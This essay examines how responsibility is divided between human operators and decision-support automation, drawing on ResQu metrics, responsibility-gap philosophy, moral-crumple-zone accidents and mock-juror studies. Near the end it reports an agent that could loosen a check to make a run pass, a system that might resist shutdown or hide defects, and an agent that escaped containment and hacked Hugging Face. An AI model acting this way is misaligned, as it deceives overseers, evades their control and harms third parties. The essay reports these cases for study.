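Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, who work in industrial engineering at Tel Aviv University, ask how much influence the operator has on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share of causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action finally taken, Y is the machine's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action for somebody who knows only how often each action occurs, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once that person has also seen the output. The score is 0 if the output always determines the action, and 1 if it gives no information about the action.

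Suppose the software recommends treatment in half of all cases and no treatment in the other half. An operator follows the advice 95% of the time, whichever way it goes. Treatment and no treatment are then equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Z|Y) = 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.29

The operator's score is therefore about 0.29. An operator who follows the advice 99% of the time scores about 0.08.

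The measure separates an operator's duties from the operator's influence. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon system that classifies possible targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They measure the ability to tell targets from other objects as sensitivity, where zero means no ability. If the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and mistakes are weighted the same way for both, the operator's score falls below 20%. The operator could reject every recommendation, but a rational operator almost never has grounds to. In this model it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, because the model ignores the time available. The difference could matter a great deal when the operator has only seconds to act.

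A serious objection is that an operator can get the highest possible score by overriding at random. Someone who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 1, because the advice doesn't help predict what that person will do. A careful expert who examines every case, and agrees with the software 99% of the time because it is right, scores 0.08. So does someone who accepts everything unread but presses the wrong button once in a hundred cases. Someone who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because the advice still predicts the action perfectly. If the earlier example contains equal numbers of each recommendation, and the overrides are divided equally between them, operators A and B each score about 0.19, although A leaves 60 errors and B leaves 24.

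Douer and Meyer assume that there is no random noise within the combined system, so any uncertainty that the machine's output leaves must come from the person. In the weapon example, they also assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is. A real log, however, contains slips and hunches as well as judgement, and the formula counts all of them as human contribution. The formula also requires behaviour to be stable over time, but operators' behaviour changes while they are learning to use a system or growing tired.

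### When more involvement makes decisions worse

The objection has some experimental support. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. On each trial, the student saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified the item. The experimenters made the items easier to tell apart for some students than for others, and every student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

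The table compares what each pairing achieved with what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved using the same information. Higher sensitivity means better decisions.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Joint sensitivity: ideal | Joint sensitivity: achieved | Human share: ideal | Human share: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 46% |
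| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% |

The second row matters most to anyone who hopes that human involvement will make a system safer. These students had poor information and an accurate system, and their share of responsibility was nearly four times the ideal. Student and system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, whereas the system alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better to follow the light every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability. Student and system together clearly outperformed each of them alone only when both were good.

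In a second experiment, 30 students with poor information used two equally sensitive systems, one of which was set to give a red light at the slightest sign of a defect. That system caught 99.6% of the defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. Its red light was right only about half the time, while its green light was right 99% of the time. The students relied far too little on the green light. Their share of responsibility was 85% with this system, but the joint sensitivity of student and system was only 1.0, no better than that of the students alone. With the other system, the students' share was 43% and the joint sensitivity was 2.0. A hospital committee that sets a very low alert threshold might therefore get more human involvement but worse decisions.

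These students trusted the machine too little, the opposite of automation bias, perhaps partly because they had a single task and learned after each trial whether they had been right. A nurse with nine patients has many tasks and may never learn whether a particular alert was correct, so automation bias may still be common on wards. The experiments do show that a high human share is not evidence of a good check.

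### Scoring a single decision

Someone judging an accident usually has only one decision to examine, which is too few to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which reported losses of over $2 billion from unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that proves correct, when so many warnings are false.

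They propose two scores for such cases. One estimates how much the operator's own observations, as opposed to the machine's output, contributed to a rational judgement of the situation. The other, which they call reasonability, compares the action taken with the best action available given the information the operator had at the time.

In their worked example, an alarm sounds for a fault that is present in 20% of cases. (They call the fault a signal, and it could equally be a disease or a fraud.) The alarm alone puts the chance of a real fault at 72%, while the operator's own observation alone puts it at 1%. Combining the two rationally gives 8%. The operator therefore rejects the alarm, but the fault turns out to be real.

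Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to any correct decision, −10 to acting on a false alarm and −20 to missing a real fault. With a 0.08 probability of a real fault, rejecting the alarm had an expected value of 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6, compared with −8.4 for accepting it. The decision to reject therefore gets the full reasonability score of 1, even though the fault was real. The operator's own information accounted for 79% of the combined judgement, so the operator was the main influence on a decision that was reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

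Reasonability partly answers the objection about random overriding, because an operator who tossed a coin here and accepted the alarm would score close to 0. But if the toss had led the operator to reject the alarm, the score would have been 1, so one decision is not enough to tell judgement from luck. The calculation also depends on what the operator saw, and after an accident the only evidence of that may be the operator's own account.

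Douer and Meyer's reasonability score depends on the units used for the payoffs. To calculate it, they raise the constant e to the power of each action's expected value, then divide the result for the chosen action by the result for the best one. In one of their examples, two actions have nearly equal expected values and the slightly worse one scores 78%. If every payoff were ten times as large, the same action would score about 9%. An investigator can use the method to work out which action the evidence favoured, but should not tell a disciplinary panel that a nurse's decision was 78% reasonable.

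## Judging whether the operator can fairly be held responsible

An operator's decision can turn out badly even when nobody in the same post could have made a better one. To judge the operator fairly, a manager or tribunal has to examine the post as well as the decision. Philosophers usually hold someone responsible only if the person had control over what happened and knew enough about it.

### Control and knowledge

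Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), holds a person responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding an action, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives. Faas, Uth and colleagues, in *Don't blame me* (2026), apply similar conditions to people overseeing a simulated delivery drone. To be responsible for a crash, the overseer must have caused or contributed to it, and understood why it was happening and how to prevent it.

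Contributing to a harm is a weaker condition than controlling it. The nurse on the sepsis ward contributed by calling the doctor, but had control only if the nurse could have prevented the harm by acting differently. A job description doesn't show whether an operator meets either condition, so someone judging a real job needs to ask more specific questions.

| Condition | Question about the post | The nurse on the sepsis ward |
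|---|---|---|
| Control | Can the person do something other than follow the recommendation? | Yes, the nurse could reassess the patient or raise a doubt with the doctor |
| Control | Would that change the outcome? | Perhaps, but the doctor decides on treatment |
| Control | Is there time to do it? | An hour on paper, a few minutes with nine patients |
| Control | What does it cost the person? | A reprimand, if managers count every late treatment as a failure |
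| Knowledge | Can the person see the facts that would show the advice to be wrong? | The cardiology notes were on another screen |
| Knowledge | Does the person know how the system tends to fail? | Only if somebody told the ward that the software never received those notes |
| Knowledge | Does the person learn afterwards whether the advice was right? | Rarely |

An operator can usually be held responsible for some parts of the work but not others. The nurse can fairly be held responsible for measuring the pulse correctly, but not for failing to guess that the data feed was incomplete. The doctor has less of an excuse, because a doctor doesn't need to understand the software to know that a large volume of fluid can harm a failing heart, and could have asked about the patient's heart before ordering the fluid.

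Ignorance also excuses less when the person chose it. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement. A commander who had the time and information to check a recommendation but chose not to had control and the means of knowing.

Whether a decision is the operator's own depends on values as well as control and knowledge. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, imagines a recruiter called Susan who uses software to rank job applicants. She understands the tool fairly well but cannot see how it weighs experience against other skills, or how it accounts for a commitment to diversity. If she follows its ranking, Zeiser considers the hiring decision less hers because it reflects values she never endorsed, even if the software made no error.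 The sepsis threshold contains a similar judgement about how many patients to treat needlessly to catch one more infection, and the doctor might have set it differently.

Zeiser distinguishes whether a person can justify a decision from whether they are to blame for it. An operator who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the decision fully and still deserve blame for using the system negligently. "I could not see how it worked" is therefore a partial defence at best, and a weak one if the operator had other ways to check.

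### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that machine learning can leave nobody who meets the two conditions. Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do.

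A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth never commanded it to. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars.

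In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Unless the programmers were negligent, Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame them for a choice they could neither predict nor control, much as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for those choices. Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be held responsible either, because nobody can punish it.

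Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so armies should not use autonomous weapons. But Matthias thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines and will have to change their moral practice and their laws.

Both examples involve machines that act alone, whereas a recommendation system leaves the last step to a person. Matthias, like Bainbridge, doubts that a person can supervise a machine that has better information or works too fast to follow. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, since a clinic with such an expert would not need the software. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem for now, but describes a fighter pilot whose computer labels nearby objects as friend or foe. If a label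 is wrong, the pilot has based the final decision on the computer's earlier, mistaken one.

Applied to an operator, the argument runs as follows.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge.
2. The operator had too little of one or the other, because they could not properly check the recommendation.
3. The developers could not foresee that the system would make this recommendation.
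4. The machine cannot be responsible.
5. Nobody else had enough control and knowledge either.
6. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Sparrow considers only programmers, commanders and the machine. In a hospital, a committee, an IT department and a manager also shaped the decision, so the claim about everybody else needs separate support there.

### Objections to the premises

A person or organisation can meet the requirement of control through an earlier decision. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. In the same way, a hospital that bought software without testing it may be responsible for a later harm that it could not have prevented when it happened.

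Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes the many ways people respond to harm, such as demanding reasons from those involved, and treats these responses as a means of locating responsibility. A patient's family can ask the committee why it chose its threshold. But someone can owe the family an explanation without deserving blame, so this reply is less helpful to anyone worried about fair punishment.

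Whether the operator lacked control and knowledge is a factual question whose answer varies from one recommendation to the next. The control-room operator who knew about the faulty sensor had reason to doubt the recommendation, while a colleague at the same screen might not have.

The claim about developers does not distinguish between foreseeing a particular harm and foreseeing the risk of harm. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, lists Himmelreich among the philosophers who deny that gaps arise. One argument for this view is that a commander may not control which target a weapon selects, but still controls whether to send it, and so whether to expose anyone to the risk of its mistakes. Suppose tests show that one sepsis alert in 500 leads to harmful treatment, and the hospital expects 10,000 alerts a year. The committee can expect about 20 patients to be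 harmed, even though it cannot know which ones.

Matthias anticipated a reply of this kind and rejected it in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle responsibility. His argument seems right for the nurse, who is treating one patient rather than an average, but wrong for the committee, which must decide whether the infections caught justify harm to 20 patients a year.

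Königs objects instead that the premises may hold in some cases, but that those cases are hard to find. He describes an engineer who builds and deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is plainly responsible because she took so little care. If someone is always to blame when there is carelessness or malice, a responsibility gap can arise only where everyone took reasonable care. Königs asks those who believe in the gap to identify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is excusable with an autonomous one, and he thinks they have not done so.

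On the sepsis ward, an investigator who accepted this objection would go back to the IT department and ask whether anyone knew the cardiology notes were missing and failed to tell the ward, before concluding that there was a gap. The objection is harder to apply where nobody has agreed what reasonable care requires. If no rule or custom sets how often a committee should review a threshold, its members can truthfully say that they neglected nothing expected of them.

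Königs also doubts that a real gap would do much harm, because careless people could still be blamed and punished, which would give others a reason to take care. It may also be fair to make someone pay compensation without blaming them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody who understands the words could be indifferent to a gap in responsibility. Their dispute is partly about language. Matthias himself describes accidents for which society blames nobody and shares the cost, such as when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

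Sparrow's concern for the bereaved is harder to set aside. He believes relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and for what reasons. Königs answers that there are other ways to show respect for the dead, such as monuments or a minute's silence; with only these, however, a family would still not know why the patient received the fluid.

### Four kinds of gap

Much of the disagreement arises because "responsibility gap" can refer to different failures. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four. A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame for the harm. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* identifies this as the gap that Matthias described. A moral accountability gap exists if the people involved cannot explain their actions to those affected. A public accountability gap exists if a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens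 or to the institutions that oversee it. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people do not recognise their duties or lack the means or motivation to carry them out.

These gaps can occur separately. If the doctor ignored a clear warning about the patient's heart, there is someone to blame and so no culpability gap. But the hospital may still be unable to tell the family why the software raised the alert, or to tell a regulator why the committee chose its threshold. Disciplining the doctor would not close either of those gaps, and the next nurse still would not know that the notes are missing.

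*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Either division is more useful to an investigator than the single term, because an organisation can often supply missing information quickly, but giving someone real control may mean redesigning the job.

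### Many hands and other barriers

A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the problem of many hands, in which somebody may well have been at fault even if an outsider cannot tell who. Königs, who traces the problem of many hands to a 1980 work by Thompson, treats it as separate because it also arises in organisations that use no autonomous systems.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine a complete record of who did what and what each person knew. If someone in that record had both control and knowledge, the hospital has a problem of many hands, and better records would help. If everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm, better records would only confirm that no one was to blame. On the sepsis ward, if an old email showed that an IT technician had reported the missing notes to a manager, the apparent gap would be an ordinary failure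 to act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility after a failure. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems, including "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a system.

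Another was the habit of treating bugs as an inevitable feature of software, which makes any particular bug seem like nobody's fault. Suppliers of AI can do the same by saying that all models make mistakes. Sparrow comes close to accepting this excuse when he argues that manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility to those who deploy it. That is reasonable if the buyer can do something about the limitation, but much less so if the supplier mentions missing heart data in an appendix that no clinician receives.

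Nissenbaum's remaining barriers were the use of the computer as a scapegoat and ownership without liability. A doctor who tells a family only that "the system flagged it" is using the computer as a scapegoat. A supplier has ownership without liability if its contract protects its rights in the software but disclaims responsibility for harm the software causes. Neither barrier depends on machine learning, and a hospital could face both with a simple drug-dose calculator.

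### Responsibility without authority

David Woods described a double bind in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack effective authority over it. Machine advice can create this bind even when the operator is formally allowed to reject it. An operator who cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice can be blamed either for following wrong advice without checking it or for rejecting correct advice. Such an operator may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

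The social scientist Albert Cherns, in his principles for designing sociotechnical systems, held that people who need equipment or other resources to do their duty should have the authority to call on them and should in return accept responsibility for using them well. On the sepsis ward, the nurse must assess every flagged patient but cannot ask for a second nurse, change the threshold or switch off an alert that is usually wrong.

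The principle also applies to people who have authority without responsibility. A committee that can change the threshold at will but never has to explain the results violates it as much as the nurse's post does.

Authority is of little use to people who cannot exercise it. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and automation share control of vehicles, therefore argue that people should have the authority they need for everything they are responsible for, and the ability to use all the authority they have.

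"Cover" has to apply task by task. An excellent nurse with twenty years' experience has more ability than most, but still cannot spot an error in data that the nurse cannot see. The ordering alone would also allow the unaccountable committee, which has so little responsibility that its authority easily covers it. Cherns's principle is needed to rule that out.

### Eight seconds to reject an alert

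In this invented case, an air traffic controller is handling 14 aircraft when software predicts that two of them will pass too close together. The software proposes turning one to the left, and will send the instruction to the pilot unless the controller rejects it within eight seconds. A neighbouring controller has just cleared a third aircraft to descend into the path of that turn, but the software has not received that clearance. The first controller's screen shows the third aircraft's altitude falling. The controller does not reject the instruction, and the turning aircraft nearly collides with the third.

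The operations manual makes the controller responsible for every instruction sent to an aircraft in the sector, and the controller had the authority to reject this one. But suppose it takes two seconds to notice an alert, two to find both aircraft and ten to check the proposed turn against the surrounding traffic. The controller would then need 14 seconds, and the software allows eight. That would be enough time to reject the turn, but not to work out whether it should be rejected.

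The controller therefore lacked the ability to exercise the authority they were given. That authority was also too limited for the responsibility they carried, because they could not pause the countdown or demand more time. A rule to reject whenever in doubt would not solve the problem, since the first two aircraft would still be converging.

The controller can still fairly be held responsible for watching the screen and for stopping a turn that is obviously wrong, such as one towards a mountain. A controller who had already noticed the third aircraft descending might have needed only a second or two to reject the turn, and could fairly be held responsible for letting it through. A controller who was reading a phone is at fault for that, but a tribunal should still ask whether an attentive controller would have caught the error.

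The organisation can test whether it is fair to hold the controller responsible by putting 20 attentive controllers through the same eight seconds in a simulator. If only two reject the turn, the controller on duty did what nine out of ten colleagues would have done, and hardly anyone can perform the duty the manual assigns.

Responsibility for the result then moves towards whoever chose the eight seconds. They may have had good reasons, because the aircraft may already have been too close to allow 14 seconds. But in that case the organisation has in effect decided to let the software issue the instruction on its own, and the people who decided this should answer for it.

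### Could the machine be accountable?

The software chose the turn, but it would be difficult to hold it to account, because under Bovens's definition an accountable actor must be able to face consequences. A modern language model could meet another part of the definition, because it can answer a tribunal's questions at length.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares a scientist with an AI agent, each trying to rescue a failed physics simulation. Either could make the run finish by loosening a check that would have revealed an error. The scientist knows that they may later lose their standing or job for doing so, and this can influence their decision. The agent has no career to protect. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but DeBardeleben regards these measures as repairs to a component, and the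 consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. He calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

Alignment, the effort to make an AI system behave as people intend, may therefore make the agent less likely to loosen the check, but it does not make the agent accountable. Nor does the ability to predict consequences, since an agent rewarded for finishing the run could foresee the hidden error and go ahead anyway. Legal liability gives the organisation a reason to prevent such shortcuts, but it affects the agent only through controls the organisation has already put in place.

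Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, imprisoning it or destroying it, and concludes that none of these would count as punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. If it could, its owners would have duties towards it, and an army would gain little by sending it to die in place of soldiers. DeBardeleben raises the more practical worry that a system designed to have a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its defects, which would make it harder to control.

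*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that machines can bear some responsibility, and points out that writers on the subject mean different things by blame. Sparrow, for instance, is mainly concerned with whether a machine can deserve punishment. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions a proposal to treat AI systems as responsible in the way organisations can be. But an organisation has money to pay a fine and managers who can change its policies. The air traffic software has neither, and blaming it would not give the operator more than the eight seconds.

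DeBardeleben's main example is an incident of July 2026. During a security test at OpenAI, an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed them one by one. But people at OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse such tasks and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the agent had "gone rogue", because on the available evidence it was still pursuing the objective it had been given. A forum looking for someone to answer for the break-in would have to start with the people who set that objective and approved the containment.

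## Predicting who will be blamed

Newspapers, police forces and juries often decide who is to blame without working out how much the operator knew and could control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happened after several well-known accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

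### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pumps started, but the operators switched them off because they thought the reactor had too much water.

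No gauge showed the operators directly how much cooling water was left, so they judged it from the level in a tank, which misled them because the tank stayed full throughout. They could stop the pumps but lacked the information to tell whether they should. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

More than a third of the reactor core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. On 11 April the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The Associated Press later reported that the operators, unable to work out what the reactor was doing, had made a small accident much worse. Only at the end of the story did it mention that control rooms were often badly designed. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would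 have been a minor incident.

The pilots of Air France 447 had only minutes to act, though their problem was simpler in principle. In June 2009, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually, and the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling switched off. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the remedy is to lower the nose. One of the two junior pilots raised it. The other tried to lower it, but neither could feel through the controls what his colleague was doing.

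When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to cause the problem. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators named the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, along with the crew's training, communication and responses. CNN's story led with the pilots' "total loss of cognitive control". Further down, CNN reported that Airbus already knew the aircraft's type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing it, though not yet on this aircraft.

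Elish traces the pattern to regulation as well as to the press. US rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification does not cover the handover itself, so if it goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially be judged to have failed.

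### Does the concept explain blame?

Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone describes what happens to operators once there is a gap in accountability, not why such gaps arise. The concept would be useless for prediction if it applied after every accident, but Elish gives a case where it does not. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had delivered the doses, but the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a *New York Times* headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake".

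Elish suggests two reasons for the difference. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign of a problem was that patients complained of pain, because the machine had indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Operators should therefore be most at risk of blame when an accident attracts attention immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

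Those are useful predictions, but Elish drew them from a handful of cases and quoted individual headlines rather than counting the coverage. Calling an operator a moral crumple zone also implies that the blame is *misattributed*, so an investigator first has to show separately that the operator had little control. This is easier for Three Mile Island than for Air France 447, where Elish accepts that the pilots should at first have had enough knowledge and time to recover. A simulator test like the one for the air traffic controller would be a better guide than the headlines.

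### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. According to the preliminary federal report, which Elish summarises, the software failed to recognise the pedestrian. The Volvo's own automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. If it had been on, the car would probably have stopped in time.

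A video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down into her lap until just before the impact. She may have been looking at the screen that monitored the software, but police believed she was streaming a television programme. The first headlines were about a robot car killing a pedestrian, but within days the coverage turned to the driver, and the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault.

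A year later, prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability while the driver still faced a possible manslaughter charge, as MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reported. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

The term "moral crumple zone" only partly fits this case. A driver who watches television neglects a duty she could have performed, at least for a while, so some blame seems fair. But her neglect does not excuse the people who disabled the Volvo's brakes and relied on one person's attention to replace them. They had more time to think about the danger than she did, and none of them faced a criminal trial.

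### Blame when a person and a machine share a task

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports experiments on whether people generally judge drivers this way. Participants read about invented crashes involving cars with two drivers, one steering and one monitoring, either of which could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the monitor wrongly intervened and steered into a pedestrian. In others, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing, much as in Tempe. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility out of 100.

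When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver. In the first study, with 786 people, a mistake added 64 points to a driver's blame rating, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. When both had made mistakes, participants rated the human 17 points higher than the machine, mostly because they were lenient towards the machine. In a second study, they gave a machine a rating of 76 when it drove alone and hit someone, but 60 when it made the same mistake under a human monitor.

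The gap was much smaller in the most realistic tests. It was 11 points among 375 people who read imitation newspaper articles, and less than 3 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The gap was consistently in the same direction, but a difference of 3 points in 100 would probably not decide many court cases.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame drivers less when they have less control. Their 250 participants read about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. The driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system, or daydreaming. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was much less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they still rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56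 points more responsible than its manufacturer. Their estimates of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how much blame they assigned.

This result supports Elish's account more directly than the headlines do. Participants gave about as much blame to a driver whose mind had wandered as to one who had chosen to read the news, and only about 10 points less to an attentive driver than to a distracted one. This suggests that they didn't blame the driver only because they saw distraction as the driver's own fault, as drunkenness would be.

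The pattern also appears in office work. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of imaginary errors in processing bank loans, with 1,801 participants in total. In one study, 602 people read about an employee who worked with either a colleague or an AI system. They learned that the team had made an error but not which member had caused it. They then assigned responsibility on a slider from 0 (the partner) to 100 (the employee). The average was about 53 when the partner was a colleague and 65 when it was an AI.

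The researchers also reported the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *d* was 0.71 when the team had falsified customers' finances and 0.60 when it had only misnumbered some files. It was 0.40 among observers in another of the studies, and people who imagined themselves as the employee also accepted more responsibility when working alongside an AI.

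Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning that participants thought the AI was less free to choose what it did. In the 602-person study, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. The slider may explain some of the rest, because it had no position for the manager who set up the team or the company that supplied the software. Participants who thought a machine could not be responsible could choose only the employee.

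*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes, whether or not the situation was difficult. The study compared a car driving itself with a person driving a car, so the automated car had no human partner who could be blamed instead. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer if the person inside could not override it. A brake pedal that the driver has little chance of using in time may therefore protect the manufacturer's reputation more than it prevents crashes.

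### Mock jurors and medical advice

In medicine, the effect of AI on blame depends heavily on whether the doctor agreed with it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed.

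| What the mock jurors were told about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the case involved no AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | Half |
| It also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its all-clears are wrong | One-third |
| It found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is infallible, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That does not obviously explain why telling jurors the error rate also helped a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Perhaps the figure reminded them that a competent reader of scans can miss a bleed.

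The order of work also affected whom jurors blamed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, described a case in which the AI found the bleed and the radiologist again missed it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, 74.7% of mock jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once alone and then again with the AI. Jurors were more forgiving after two readings, even though the radiologist had missed the bleed both times, presumably because the first reading looked like independent judgement.

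*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied treatment instead of diagnosis. In its scenarios, an AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of a chemotherapy drug, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. The researchers recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 Americans and analysed responses from the 1,356 who passed the comprehension checks. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

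*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans. The table arranges the American ratings from both experiments by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | 2021: AI advised it | 2021: AI advised the other dose | 2026: AI advised it | 2026: AI advised the other dose |
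|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In the 2021 results, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave (*d* was 0.76 for the standard dose and 0.67 for the nonstandard one). Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. Agreement with the software therefore affected the rating more than agreement with ordinary medical practice. A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose went against both and received the lowest rating. The gap between accepting and rejecting that advice was very large (*d* = 1.14).

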